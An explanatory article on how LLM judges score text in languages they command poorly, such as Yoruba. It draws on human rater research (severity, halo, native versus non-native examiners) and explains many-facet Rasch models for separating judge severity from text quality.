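# How LLM judges err in languages they command poorly

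## LLM judges, languages and the vocabulary of rating

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue, answer and rewrite text. Developers now also use LLMs as judges, prompting them to score, compare or label texts, usually ones that another model wrote. LLM judges are fast and cheap, and a single judge can grade texts in dozens of languages, though it handles some far better than others. Language testing, the field behind examinations such as TOEFL, has studied the same problem in human examiners for about a century, and much of its vocabulary also applies to LLM judges.

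Suppose a team builds an assistant that answers health questions in English and in Yoruba, a West African language with more than 40 million speakers. Nobody on the team reads Yoruba. They take an English answer they know to be good, pay for a translation, and have an LLM judge score both versions from 1 to 5. The English gets a 5 and the Yoruba a 3. The translation may be bad, or it may be fine and the judge scores Yoruba more harshly. The judge may also understand little of the text and have returned a number near the middle. The team can't tell from the score which explanation is right, and a 5 would have been just as hard to interpret.

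Those scores are invented, but measured ones can be worse. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (October 2026) varied the instructions given to four freely downloadable models, which scored texts in 27 languages, most of them human-written reference texts. When they translated the instructions from English into Yoruba, Aya Expanse 32B's mean score for identical texts fell by 2.16 points, more than half the range of a 1–5 scale. Gemma 3 27B's mean rose by 0.76, and the means from two sizes of Qwen 2.5 hardly changed. Part of Aya's drop may come from faults in the Yoruba instructions, which the scores can't distinguish from faults in the judge. Mehrabi and colleagues list only the French, Spanish, Catalan and Persian templates as verified. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so a current judge might behave differently.

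### What a judge receives and returns

A judge's input is ordinary text: a role, a set of criteria with a scale (the rubric), the question, the answer, and the form the reply should take. *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Typographical Noise in Yorùbá QA* (Okewunmi, James and Fajemila, 2025), which studies how badly typing errors in a Yoruba question damage a model's answer, includes a complete example. The prompt told the judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to "assume the role of a native Yoruba speaker with deep linguistic knowledge", score each answer from 1 to 5 for fluency, accuracy and comprehension, and say whether the answer was a refusal. Assigning this role may affect how a model uses the Yoruba it has, but it cannot improve the model's knowledge of the language. The task is hard because Yoruba marks tone with accents, which can turn one word into another: *Ògún* is a god, *ogun* is war and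 *ogún* is twenty.

The judge's output is also text, from which a program extracts the numbers. It often includes a short justification, but a fluent justification is no evidence that the judge understood the answer.

This format, in which the judge gives one score to one answer, is called pointwise judging. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. People usually test a pairwise judge by its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it picks the answer known to be better. A pointwise score rates how good an answer is, which a pairwise verdict does not, but the score also depends on how the judge tends to use the scale, and that may change with the language.

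A reward model also scores answers, but its developers train it on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, until it gives the preferred answer the higher number. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Ej Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) tested four reward models alongside four prompted judges. The judges got a rubric in each language and answered on a 1–5 scale. The reward models got only the question and the answer, and returned a continuous number. That number can be negative and has no fixed minimum or maximum, so a score of −4 can be interpreted only by knowing what else the model scores at −4.

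Developers use these scores mainly to rank models, filter answers and train models. As an example of ranking, Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026), in *AFRILANGTUTOR*, trained language tutors for ten African languages and used GPT-5.2 as judge to measure how much the tutors outperformed the models they started from. In filtering, a system shows, stores or trains on an answer only if its score passes a threshold. In training, the scores steer a model towards higher-scoring answers, so the model is also rewarded for answers that the scorer mistakenly rates highly.

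The effect of a scoring error depends on how the scores are used. If a judge scores everything in Yoruba half a point too high, its scores can still rank two Yoruba tutors correctly. But they cannot show whether a Yoruba tutor is better than a Hausa one, and if all languages share a threshold, some Yoruba answers will pass that would have failed in English.

### Resource level, and who is there to check

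Researchers sort languages by resource level, meaning how much text and labelled data exist for each. Resource level is a rough proxy for how well models command a language, and measures of it do not fully agree. Ej Zhou and colleagues use a language's share of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. A widely used scale from 2020 runs from class 0 to class 5 according to the labelled data available. Mehrabi and colleagues use four tiers, with English, French, German and Spanish at the top and eighteen African languages, including Yoruba, at the bottom. Arabic is in the highest class of the 2020 scale but only in the second of these tiers. The number of speakers is a poor guide to a language's resource level. Catalan, for example, has far fewer speakers than Yoruba but ranks above it on both the 2020 scale and the four tiers.

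Belay and colleagues write that 95% of the world's 7,000 or so languages lack enough text to train a language model, setting the minimum at 100,000 sentences. English has 1.8 billion documents in MADLAD-400, a large training corpus. Some of the ten African languages in their study have less than 0.01% of that, or under 180,000 documents.

A judge's competence gap is the drop in its ability to assess text when it moves from a language it commands well to one it commands poorly. One would expect a gap in languages with less available text, and *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), by Xiaolin Zhou and colleagues, found one in pairwise judging, where judges did consistently better in European languages than in Asian and African ones. However, *M-GATE* (2026) compares the average of three judges with the average of three people, item by item, and reports agreement no weaker in low-resource languages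 than in high-resource ones. A team can therefore use resource level to decide where to look for problems, but not to determine whether a particular judge has them on a particular task.

People will want an LLM judge most in languages that have little text. Older automatic measures of text quality compare a model's output with a reference that a person wrote in the same language, and most languages have no such references. A judge needs only a prompt. Okewunmi and colleagues tried BERTScore, which compares texts by the numerical representations that a smaller language model gives them. They considered it unreliable for Yoruba because the models behind it had seen too little of the language, so they added a judge. But a shortage of Yoruba text is a reason to doubt the judge as well. People who read the language could check the judge by scoring a sample, but a team that could easily arrange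 that would have had less need of a judge.

A 2026 survey of the ACL Anthology, the main online archive of computational linguistics papers, found 650 papers that mention LLM judges, of which 33 were in scope as multilingual or low-resource. Nineteen of the 33 covered at least one language from classes 0 to 3 of the 2020 scale, which the surveyors counted as low-resource. The only sub-Saharan African languages in those 19 papers were Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba.

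In 23 of the 33 papers the researchers compared the judge with human ratings, expert opinion or trusted labels in at least one language. That sounds respectable until one asks which language. A count from the surveyors' own table gives this breakdown:

| Check against people or trusted labels | Papers |
|---|---|
| In every language where the judge was used | 15 |
| In some of those languages | 3 |
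| In English only | 2 |
| Languages not stated | 3 |
| No such check | 10 |

One of the English-only cases was a judge of dialogue coherence built for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese. Its developers tested it against human ratings only in English, where ratings already existed and the judge's reliability was least in doubt. In two of the ten cases in the last row, the only test was whether the judge agreed with itself. The surveyors count the other eight as having no direct evaluation of the judge. Three of those eight, including the Yoruba typing-error study, used the judge on low-resource languages.

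Fifteen of the 33 papers relied on a single family of judge models, ten of them on GPT. The true number of single-family papers is probably sixteen, because the survey lists three judges for the Yoruba study, which used only Gemini. The survey covers papers from one archive that appeared between 2023 and 2025, so practice may have improved since.

### The ways a rater can fail

Psychologists were already listing the faults of human raters in the 1920s. Eckes's guest editorial *Rater effects* (2017) names severity, central tendency, halo and bias. Myford and Wolfe's *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003) adds randomness, or inconsistency. LLM judges show versions of all five.

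**Severity** is a steady tendency to score lower than other raters, or than a trusted benchmark, on texts of the same quality. Its opposite is leniency. Eckes calls severity the most pervasive and damaging rater effect. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models from four providers score the same 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. The harshest and the most lenient models differed by 219 points on average, although all twelve tracked the human scores about equally well. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) reports a similar gap in a low-resource language. On one of its four criteria, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the human annotator put the responses in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.88) but gave the same score only 22% of the time. The judge's mean was 1.56 and the annotator's 0.77. Because there was only one annotator, this difference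 could equally mean that the human was harsh. Separating severity from the quality of the text requires a statistical model such as the Rasch model.

**Inconsistency** means that a rater's scores vary for reasons unrelated to the text. A simple test in pairwise judging is to swap the order of the two answers and ask again. In *BabelJudge* (2026), the small model Qwen2.5-7B kept its verdict in only 48% of Swahili pairs, when tossing a coin each time would give about 50%.

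**Central tendency** is the habit of giving scores too close to the middle of the scale, so that good and bad texts get scores that are too similar. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), a study of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, contains a clear example. Native speakers gave the competing models mean scores from 1.16 to 3.82, while the LLM judges' means ranged only from 1.89 to 2.89. The judges also rated an old GPT-2 model above a much larger Russian model, YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B, on language quality, while the native speakers ranked them the other way round.

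**Halo** is the influence of one overall impression on every sub-score. It is hard to spot from scores alone. In the Yoruba typing-error study, the judge's marks for comprehension and accuracy fall by almost the same amount as the errors increase. For one model, comprehension falls from 4.9 to 2.3 and accuracy from 4.8 to 2.2. This could be halo, but the marks could equally be correct, since a model that misreads a question will seldom answer it correctly. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that LLM judges show more halo than trained people do, and asking for each sub-score in a separate call halved the effect.

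**Bias**, in the testing sense, is severity that depends on something identifiable, such as a group of candidates, a type of task or a kind of text. For example, an examiner may be fair to most candidates and hard on one group. For a multilingual judge, the obvious grouping is by language, and the language offset is the part of its score that depends on the text's language rather than its quality. Texts can also be grouped by author. In the Yoruba study, Gemini 2.0 Flash was both the judge and one of the three models under test. At the highest level of typing errors, it gave its own answers 4.7 for fluency, GPT-4o's 4.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 4.0. Gemini may well have written the best Yoruba, but without scores from Yoruba readers, nobody can tell whether its answers were better or whether it favoured its own wording.

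### Errors that averaging removes, and errors that it leaves

In the simplest case one can write a judge's score as a sum:

score = quality + language offset + random error

Averaging independent scores divides their random error by the square root of the number of scores. A typical random error of 0.8 points on a single answer falls to 0.08 points over 100 answers. Averaging does not reduce an offset, so a result with an offset of half a point looks precise but is still wrong by about half a point.

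Inconsistency is mostly error that shrinks as more answers are added. The exception is a judge that favours whichever answer comes first. It will do so every time, and only running each pair in both orders cancels the effect. Severity, bias, halo and central tendency also remain however many answers are added. The sum above does not represent central tendency, because central tendency squeezes the differences between texts instead of moving all their scores by the same amount.

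Asking the same judge the same question again helps even less. Sunkavalli had each judge score every essay at least three times. One or two calls were enough for a stable score, but on three of the four English essay sets the judges still did worse than a second trained human rater. Models command both English and Portuguese well, so these results do not yet reflect any gap in language competence.

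*Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) shows that an LLM judge can be consistent but inaccurate in African languages. The researchers ran a judge three times to mark and label passages in AI-generated stories. They measured overlap with the F1 score, which runs from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. On Hausa stories, the judge's marked passages overlapped at 0.82 between runs. Their overlap with the passages that human annotators had marked was 0.08 under strict matching and 0.20 when partial overlaps counted. Some of that gap comes from disagreement among the annotators, who agreed with each other less than the judge agreed with itself. Even so, a team that had only rerun the judge would have seen no problem. Eckes gives the same warning about human raters, who can agree closely and still be inaccurate.

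Averaging the scores of several judges works better if their errors point in different directions, but the average can then hide how each judge is scoring. Translating the instructions into Yoruba changed the four judges' scores by −2.16, +0.76, +0.03 and −0.02. The mean change was a modest −0.35, but one judge's scores fell far more than that, another's rose, and the other two barely changed.

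## What studies of native and non-native human raters found

If a rater's language background led to predictable errors, a team could correct for them before collecting any scores. Examination boards also need to know whether people who learned English as a foreign language can grade it as well as native speakers do. Researchers have asked four questions, and the answers differ: are non-native raters harsher, are they less consistent, do they reward different things, and does knowing a test-taker's first language change the scores a rater gives?

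### Severity

*An investigation into variability of tasks and teacher-judges in second language oral performance assessment* (Kim, 2005) is an unusually well documented comparison of native and non-native raters, and an article with the same design followed in 2009. Ten Korean students at a language institute in Montreal took a computer-based spoken English test with eight questions, ranging from describing a library's layout to congratulating a friend. Twelve Canadian and twelve Korean teachers of English then scored every answer from 1 to 4. The scale measured only how successfully the student had communicated, and the teachers had to explain each score in writing.

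Kim used a many-facet Rasch model, which puts raters' severity and students' ability on one scale, in units called logits. If one rater is a logit harsher than another, a student's odds of getting the higher of two neighbouring scores are about 37% of what they would be with the more lenient rater. The Canadians' severity averaged 0.58 logits and the Koreans' 0.51, a difference that could easily be chance. Individual teachers differed far more than the two groups did, ranging from −0.60 to 1.64. The harshest was Korean and the most lenient was Canadian, but each group had teachers near both extremes. After adjustment for everything else, the harshest teacher's average score was about 1.7 out of 4 and the most lenient teacher's was about 2.8.

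Kim's study had only twelve teachers in each group, though, so it makes a large difference in harshness unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one. By a rough calculation from its averages and spreads, the true gap could be anywhere from the Koreans being 0.4 logits harsher to the Canadians being 0.6 logits harsher.

Two later comparisons of teachers, *Judgments of oral proficiency by non-native and native English speaking teacher raters* (Zhang and Elder, 2011) and *Native and Non-Native Raters of L2 Speaking Performance* (Bogorevich), had the same result. But *An investigation into native and non-native teachers' assessment of Chinese students' English writing* (Rao and Liu) found that native speakers gave every essay higher scores. Kim also describes two older studies that disagree, one by Fayer and Krasinski (1987) and one by Brown (1995).

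| Study | Raters | What they scored | Harsher group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | 12 Canadian and 12 Korean teachers | Spoken English of 10 Korean students | No reliable difference |
| Zhang and Elder | 19 native and 20 non-native teachers | Spoken English of 30 students in China | No reliable difference |
| Bogorevich | 23 North American and 23 Russian teachers | Spoken English of 75 Arabic, Chinese and Russian speakers | No reliable difference |
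| Brown | 33 native and non-native speakers of Japanese, either teachers or travel guides | Spoken Japanese of 51 candidates, some from the travel industry | No reliable difference |
| Fayer and Krasinski | 40 native speakers of English and 88 of Spanish | Spoken English of 7 Puerto Rican students | Non-native |
| Rao and Liu | Native and non-native teachers | Essays by Chinese students | Non-native |

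No single feature of the study designs explains why the results differ. The rating scale doesn't, because Kim's raters and Zhang and Elder's had no detailed criteria, Bogorevich's used the official TOEFL speaking rubric, and all three studies found native and non-native raters about equally severe. Professional experience is a more likely explanation, since teachers may have learned to score alike where ordinary listeners have not. But Rao and Liu's raters were also teachers. They scored writing instead of speech, which may matter, though one study of essays is weak evidence for that.

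Part of the apparent conflict comes from how later papers summarise earlier ones. Bogorevich lists Brown among the researchers who found non-native raters harsher. According to Kim, Brown found native speakers slightly harsher, though not significantly so, and concluded that "there is little evidence that native speakers are more suitable than non-native speakers". Bogorevich also cites a 1989 study by Barnwell as evidence that native speakers are harsher. But Kim reports that Barnwell compared trained examiners with untrained native speakers of Spanish in judging four American students, so the result may be due as much to training as to first language.

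### Consistent scores, different reasons

The studies agree that native and non-native raters are similarly consistent. The Rasch model predicts each score from the rater's severity and the student's ability, and a rater whose scores stray too far from the predictions counts as inconsistent. Kim found one inconsistent teacher among the Canadians and two among the Koreans. In Bogorevich's study, 11 of the 23 North Americans and 15 of the 23 Russians fell inside the target range. Zhang and Elder found no difference in consistency between their groups.

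*How Do Raters From India Perform in Scoring the TOEFL iBT Speaking Section* (Xi and Mollaun, 2009) is the study closest to real examining. It used 26 trained and certified raters in Mumbai, who all spoke English and at least one Indian language. With much the same training as the test's American raters receive, they scored both Indian and non-Indian test-takers as well as the regular raters did.

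Raters can give equal scores for different reasons. Kim sorted the teachers' comments by topic. Language use, which covered vocabulary, grammar, pronunciation and fluency, made up 66.5% of the Canadians' comments and 60.2% of the Koreans'. A larger share of the Koreans' comments was about how well the student had organised the answer (19.0% against 13.8%). Zhang and Elder's results seem to show the reverse. Their non-native teachers commented more on the students' linguistic resources, while the native speakers commented on a wider range of features, including how students interacted and how they worked around gaps in what they could say.

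The studies categorized fluency differently, which may explain some of this. Kim counted it as language use, whereas Zhang and Elder gave it its own category, in which their two groups did not differ. The tasks were also different. Zhang and Elder used recordings of a Chinese national test in which students talk to an examiner and to each other, so raters could comment on interaction, while Kim's students talked to a computer.

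In *Comparing Native and Nonnative Teachers' Evaluations of Error Seriousness*, Schmitt asked Japanese teachers of English and their native-speaking colleagues to rate the seriousness of errors in student compositions. The Japanese teachers judged grammatical errors more harshly. Rao and Liu also found that native speakers were more forgiving of faults in grammar and sentence structure. A rater's job can also matter. In Brown's study, teachers were stricter on grammar, vocabulary and fluency, while raters from the travel industry were stricter on pronunciation. Training with explicit criteria did not remove the difference.

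Kim's two groups also used the scale differently on some tasks. On the question about congratulating a friend, the two middle scores, 2 and 3, covered about 4.0 logits of ability for the Canadian raters and 3.0 for the Korean raters. A student therefore had to be further from the middle in ability to get any other score from a Canadian. This was one question out of eight, and Kim warns that the estimates for it are imprecise. Still, two groups can be equally severe on average and give the same student different scores, which a comparison of their averages alone would not show.

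### Knowing the test-taker's first language

The groups differ more clearly when raters have a connection to the test-taker's first language. In *Raters' L2 background as a potential source of bias in rating oral performance*, Winke, Gass and Myford (2013) recruited 107 raters, most of whom had studied Spanish, Chinese or Korean. The raters scored 432 samples of spoken English from 72 native speakers of those languages. Raters who had learned Spanish were more lenient with Spanish speakers, and raters who had learned Chinese were more lenient with Chinese speakers. In a longer 2011 report, *The Relationship Between Raters' Prior Language Study*, the same researchers add that only some raters showed the effect. All the raters had four hours of training.

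Bogorevich found something similar when raters and speakers shared a first language. The Russian teachers were more lenient than the North Americans by a negligible 0.14 logits with Arabic speakers and 0.12 with Chinese speakers, but by 0.54 with Russian speakers. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as 0.54 about one time in 28, and Bogorevich made three such comparisons, so the result is weak on its own. It is more credible because Winke and colleagues' much larger study found an effect in the same direction.

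In Fayer and Krasinski's study, however, the Spanish-speaking raters shared a first language with the Puerto Rican students but were harder on them and more irritated by their mistakes. Johnson and Lim (2009), in *The influence of rater language background on writing performance assessment*, analysed scores from an international English examination whose raters included two native speakers of Spanish, one of Korean, and one person bilingual in Filipino and Chinese. Across test-takers from 21 language groups, each rater's bias for or against any group was minimal and followed no pattern related to language.

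Accent could reconcile most of these findings. Johnson and Lim's raters scored essays, which have no accent to recognise. In *Cognitive Processes of Native and Nonnative Teachers as Raters of L2 Speaking Performance* (2018), Bogorevich studied five American and five Russian teachers as they scored speech, and found that familiarity with an accent was one reason their scores varied. Native speakers can have that familiarity too. In *Rater Effects in ITA Testing*, Hsieh (2011) compared 13 teachers of English as a second language with 32 American undergraduates and found that experience with accented speech shaped their judgements. But accent is not the only possible explanation, because Johnson and Lim's raters were also working examiners, and only four of them had a first language other than English.

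In the study by Winke and colleagues, raters who had studied Spanish may have given Spanish speakers higher scores because they understood more of what the speakers said in English, not because they were lenient. If so, the higher scores could be right and the other raters' scores too low. A Rasch analysis cannot show which scores are right, because it measures each rater against the rest.

### What training changes

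Kang, Rubin and Kermad (2019), in *The effect of training and rater differences on oral proficiency assessment*, asked 82 untrained people to score 112 speech samples from TOEFL candidates. About 20% of the variation in scores was associated with the raters' backgrounds and attitudes, and the strongest predictor was whether the rater was a native speaker. The 20% figure is at the lower end of the 20–30% that Kang (2008) found in *Ratings of L2 Oral Performance in English*.

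Kang and colleagues then gave brief online training to some of the harshest and most lenient raters, and the influence of background dropped sharply. Training could explain why studies of professional raters so often find no difference between native and non-native raters. But some of the drop may have happened without training, because raters chosen for their extreme scores tend to look less extreme the second time. The researchers claim an effect only "in the short run".

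Training improves raters' consistency more than it corrects their severity. Davis (2014), who studied 20 teachers before and after training, notes that essay raters tend to become more consistent with themselves as they gain experience, but their scores do not necessarily move closer to those of other raters. Experience can even increase the differences between raters. Shi, Wang and Wen, in *Teaching Experience and Evaluation of Second-Language Students' Writing*, had 46 teachers in China score ten essays, and the most experienced teachers gave significantly lower scores to four of the essays.

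There is better evidence for formal training than for experience alone. Kim describes a 1992 study in which Shohamy, Gordon and Kraemer had four groups of five raters score 50 pieces of writing. Trained raters agreed with one another more than untrained raters did, and being a teacher made no difference to agreement.

Boards can also train raters for a particular group of test-takers, with mixed results. Xi and Mollaun gave half their Indian raters special training in scoring Indian speakers. Those raters then scored Indian speakers more consistently and felt more confident. Wei (2017) trained Chinese and Indian raters to recognise and accept features of Chinese and Indian English, and the raters came to differ more in severity, perhaps because some became more tolerant of these features than others did. A board therefore cannot assume that raters given the same instructions will end up equally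 severe.

### The native speaker as the standard

Most of these comparisons treat the native speaker's score as correct by definition and judge the non-native rater against it. Language testers object to this for several reasons, one of which is that it's hard to say who counts as a native speaker. Two of Kim's twelve "native" raters had grown up with German or Romanian, and Kim included them because English had become their stronger language.

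Native speakers also disagree with one another. *Rater judgment and English language speaking proficiency* (Chalhoub-Deville and Wigglesworth, 2005) compared teachers in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States who scored the same kind of speaking test. The Americans were the most lenient and the British the harshest. In an earlier study by Chalhoub-Deville of how raters judged spoken Arabic, which Kim also describes, native speakers in Lebanon who were not teachers relied mainly on grammar and pronunciation, while native-speaking teachers in the United States put more weight on creativity and information.

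Another objection is that many people use English mainly with other non-native speakers, and Wei argues that an international test should reflect this. The choice of standard can also affect which raters look harsh. According to Kim, a 1997 study by Hill found native speakers significantly more severe when the standard was a competent non-native user of English instead of an ideal native speaker.

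A team that recruits people to check an LLM judge in Yoruba will face the same problem. Native speakers are the obvious choice because the answers are for them, but each has their own severity as a rater and probably their own regional norm. The team will have to decide what good Yoruba means for its purpose and get scores from more than one person.

### How far the comparison with LLM judges goes

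The human studies are less relevant to LLM judges than the shared vocabulary suggests, mainly because their non-native raters were so good at English. Of Kim's twelve Korean teachers, six described their English as advanced and six as near-native, and ten had a master's degree from an English-speaking country. Xi and Mollaun's raters had passed certification. Because the studies varied where raters came from but kept their command of English high, they cannot show what happens when a rater barely reads the language.

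The raters also knew more English than the students they were grading. An LLM judge may instead have to grade Yoruba text by someone who writes the language far better than the judge reads it. Peer assessment comes a little closer to this, though a peer is still roughly as proficient as the person being graded. Caban, in *Rater Group Bias in Speaking Assessment of Four L1 Japanese ESL Students*, included a group of peers alongside trained native and Japanese raters and untrained native speakers, but four students were too few to show how a rater's own proficiency affects the scores. A true equivalent would have first-year students of Yoruba grade essays by Yoruba novelists, which examination boards have little reason to study because they would never hire such examiners.

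Another difference is that everyone in these studies scored performances in only one language. Kim's Korean teachers never graded Korean answers on the same scale, so we can't tell from their scores whether a 3 for English would have meant the same as a 3 for Korean. The studies can measure whether a rater favours test-takers from one background over another, but not the kind of language offset that worries the team with the English and Yoruba health assistant.

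Human raters can also decline to score an answer, an option that LLM judges often lack. The teachers in Kim's study could mark an answer as not ratable, and Kim excluded eight of the 80 answers for that reason. The problem there was the students' English, but a human examiner whose own command of the language was too weak to follow a text would presumably say so too. An LLM judge told to return a number from 1 to 5 will usually return one. A "cannot assess" option is easy to add to the prompt, but it would help only if the judge used it when appropriate, which a team would have to test.

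The most useful lesson that seems to carry over to LLM judges is that a group label predicts little about an individual. The gap between Kim's harshest and most lenient teachers was more than thirty times the gap between the two national averages. LLM judges are at least as hard to predict, as Mehrabi and colleagues found with Yoruba instructions. A team therefore can't rely on a label such as "multilingual" without checking the particular judge it plans to use.

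The findings on rater training apply only partly to LLM judges. Training teaches people who already understand what they are hearing or reading how to turn that understanding into a score. A clearer rubric might do the same for an LLM judge in a language it commands well, but the human evidence gives no reason to expect a rubric to make up for missing vocabulary or grammar.

The effect of familiarity is harder to apply to LLM judges. An LLM has no first language in the human sense, but its training text may contain far more English than Yoruba. It might therefore rate Yoruba more favourably when it follows English patterns, much as some of Winke and colleagues' raters favoured speakers whose language they had studied. This would have to be tested on LLM judges, because the human studies concern people listening to accents.

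The human studies also suggest, more tentatively, how a weak judge might fail. Kim describes a "play-it-safe" rater, who gives much the same score to every answer, and found none among the 24 teachers. That is unsurprising, since they could all understand the students. A rater who can't tell good answers from bad has more reason to play safe. If LLM judges behave the same way, those with a poor command of a language might first show central tendency, even when their average scores look normal. This is an inference from how people behave, but teams could check for it as well as for harshness.

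## Separating a rater's severity from the quality of the text

A single low score doesn't show whether the rater was harsh or the text was weak, but a larger set of scores can, if the raters scored some of the same texts. The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which Kim used to compare Canadian and Korean teachers. Michael Linacre published it in 1989 as an extension of Georg Rasch's 1960 model for tests. Examination boards use it to adjust for harsh and lenient examiners, and researchers have recently begun applying it to LLM judges.

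### Odds, logits and a worked example

When raters can only pass or fail a text, a text with an 80% chance of passing has odds of 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4 to 1. The Rasch model uses the natural logarithm of these odds, measured in logits. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, positive values mean a pass is more likely, and negative values mean a fail is more likely. Log-odds can be any number, so the model can add and subtract effects without producing a probability above 1 or below 0.

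With only two possible scores, and leaving criteria aside, the model is:

log-odds of a pass = text quality − rater severity

Suppose a text has a quality of 1.0. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the log-odds of a pass are 1.5, which gives odds of about 4.5 to 1 and a probability of about 0.82. For a harsh rater with a severity of +0.5, the log-odds are 0.5, the odds about 1.65 to 1, and the probability about 0.62. The same text fails 18% of the time with the lenient rater and 38% with the harsh one.

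Severity matters most for borderline texts. A text with a quality of 4.0 would pass 99% of the time with the lenient rater and 97% with the harsh one, although the raters are still one logit apart.

Most rating scales have more than two scores, and raters often mark several criteria, such as grammar and content. The full model therefore has two more terms:

log-odds of score k rather than k − 1 = text quality − rater severity − criterion difficulty − threshold k

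Criterion difficulty is how hard it is to score well on one criterion compared with the others. A threshold is how hard it is to get from one score to the next, so a 1–5 scale has four thresholds. If raters rarely give a 5, the threshold between 4 and 5 is high.

### Why raters must share texts

If the two raters from the example independently pass or fail the same large set of texts, only the texts they disagree on show who is harsher. The model predicts that the lenient rater will have passed the text in about 73% of these disagreements, 2.7 times as often as the harsh one. That ratio is the same for good and bad texts, because subtracting one rater's log-odds from the other's cancels out the quality of the text. A researcher can therefore infer from a 73–27 split that the raters' severity differs by one logit. Software does the equivalent for all raters, texts and criteria at once.

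The calculation fails if no shared texts link the raters, directly or through other raters. If one rater marks texts 1 to 50 and another marks texts 51 to 100, a low average from the first could mean that the rater is harsh or that the texts are poor. A third rater who marks some texts from each half links the two, and examination boards often rely on such chains because examiners' time is expensive. LLM judges are cheap enough for each to score every text, since Sunkavalli paid only about $460 for some 110,000 judge calls.

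### How much severity matters in a real examination

*Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments* (Eckes, 2005) applied the model to a German-language examination for foreign applicants to German universities. Two raters marked each performance. The raters were experienced teachers of German whom the test's organisers had trained, licensed and monitored.

The 29 writing raters still spanned 4.26 logits of severity, about a third of the range of ability among the roughly 1,360 candidates. The 31 speaking raters spanned 2.85 logits. The model put one candidate's writing ability at 4.35 logits. By a calculation from Eckes's estimates, on a criterion of average difficulty, the harshest rater would choose the top level over the one below it for this candidate about 18% of the time, and the most lenient rater about 94% of the time.

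The model can also estimate a "fair score", the score a candidate would have received from a rater of average severity. One candidate was scored by the harshest rater and a slightly harsh one, and the fair score raised the result by one level. Another was scored by two very lenient raters and would have dropped a level. Fair scores would have changed the level of 13.5% of candidates in writing and 17.1% in speaking. The organisers later began awarding levels by fair score, and in training they emphasised making raters consistent more than making them equally severe.

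Differences in severity were far smaller when raters had less room for judgement. In *Rater-Mediated Listening Assessment*, Eckes (2020) had nine raters and one expert mark short answers from the same examination's listening section as right or wrong, using a list of correct answers. The severity of all ten fell within a range of 0.28 logits. Judging the overall quality of a chatbot's answer is more like marking an essay than checking short answers against a list, so large differences in severity between LLM judges shouldn't be surprising.

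### Fit statistics and interactions

Fit statistics measure how far a rater's scores stray from the model's predictions. For each score, one subtracts the prediction, divides by the spread the model expects, and squares the result. Outfit is the plain average of these squares, so a few scores far from their predictions can dominate it. Infit gives more weight to scores on texts near the rater's own borderline, where a score carries the most information.

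A rater who behaves as the model expects gets a value of about 1. In the worked example, the squared value is about 4.5 if the lenient rater fails the text and about 0.22 if they pass it. Since the rater passes it 82% of the time, the long-run average is 1. Values well above 1 mean erratic scoring, while values well below 1 mean that the scores vary too little, which can be a sign of central tendency or halo. Analysts often accept values from 0.5 to 1.5, or from 0.7 to 1.3 for a stricter check. Under the strict limits, none of the TestDaF writing raters was too erratic, but about a quarter gave scores that varied too little.

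Researchers capture a rater's bias on one group of texts or one question by adding an interaction term, which measures that rater's extra severity there. In the listening study, one rater's overall severity was ordinary, at 0.12 logits. On one question, though, the rater accepted only 92 of 196 answers, while the model predicted about 120. The rater's severity on that question was 0.90 logits.

With enough combinations, some will look unusual by chance. Eckes tested 150 pairs of raters and questions, and only this one remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Interactions were much more common in the writing section of the 2002 examination, where 38% of the pairs of raters and criteria departed clearly from the model. Raters who agreed on what makes a good essay could still differ over how strictly to mark its language.

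### Adding language to the model

For a multilingual judge, the natural additions are a language term and a judge-by-language term:

log-odds of the higher score = text quality − judge severity − criterion difficulty − threshold − language term − judge-by-language term

The language term is the penalty or bonus that the panel of judges gives to one language. The judge-by-language term is how far one judge departs from the panel in that language. Together they make up the language offset, in logits instead of points.

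Ordinary scores can't determine the language term. Suppose a panel's scores for an assistant's answers average 1.5 logits in English and 0.5 in Yoruba. The Yoruba answers may be worse, with an average quality of 0.5 and no language penalty, or they may be as good as the English ones, with a penalty of 1.0. Both explanations predict the same scores, since 0.5 − 0 = 1.5 − 1.0. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Collecting more answers won't solve it, and neither will adding judges, because the new judges may share the penalty.

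In Eckes's study of human raters, women scored 0.44 logits higher than men in the writing section. That could have been bias in their favour or a real difference in ability. He concluded that it was not bias only because earlier research, including a review of 165 studies, had led him to expect women to do slightly better. There is no comparable research on how good a particular model's Yoruba answers should be.

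Scores alone can still show that judges disagree about a language. If judge A is 0.2 logits harsher than judge B on the English answers and 1.2 logits harsher on the Yoruba ones, A penalises Yoruba, relative to English, by one logit more than B does. But the scores can't show whether A is too harsh on Yoruba or B is too lenient.

One solution is to use parallel items, which are the same questions and answers in both languages. The analyst can then assume that the two texts in each pair are equally good and attribute any gap in their scores to the judge. But if translation has made the Yoruba version clumsy, the estimate of the judge's severity will wrongly include the effect of the poor translation.

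Versions of a test question that should be equivalent do not always behave alike. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared how the items in MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, ranked by difficulty in eleven languages. Agreement between the rankings was 0.54, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). It was 0.56 without the six Indo-European languages, so their similarity had not inflated the figure. The difficulties come from models answering questions, not judges scoring answers, and they may reflect the models' own weaknesses as well as the translations. Still, the result is a reason to have readers check parallel items before assuming that the versions are equal.

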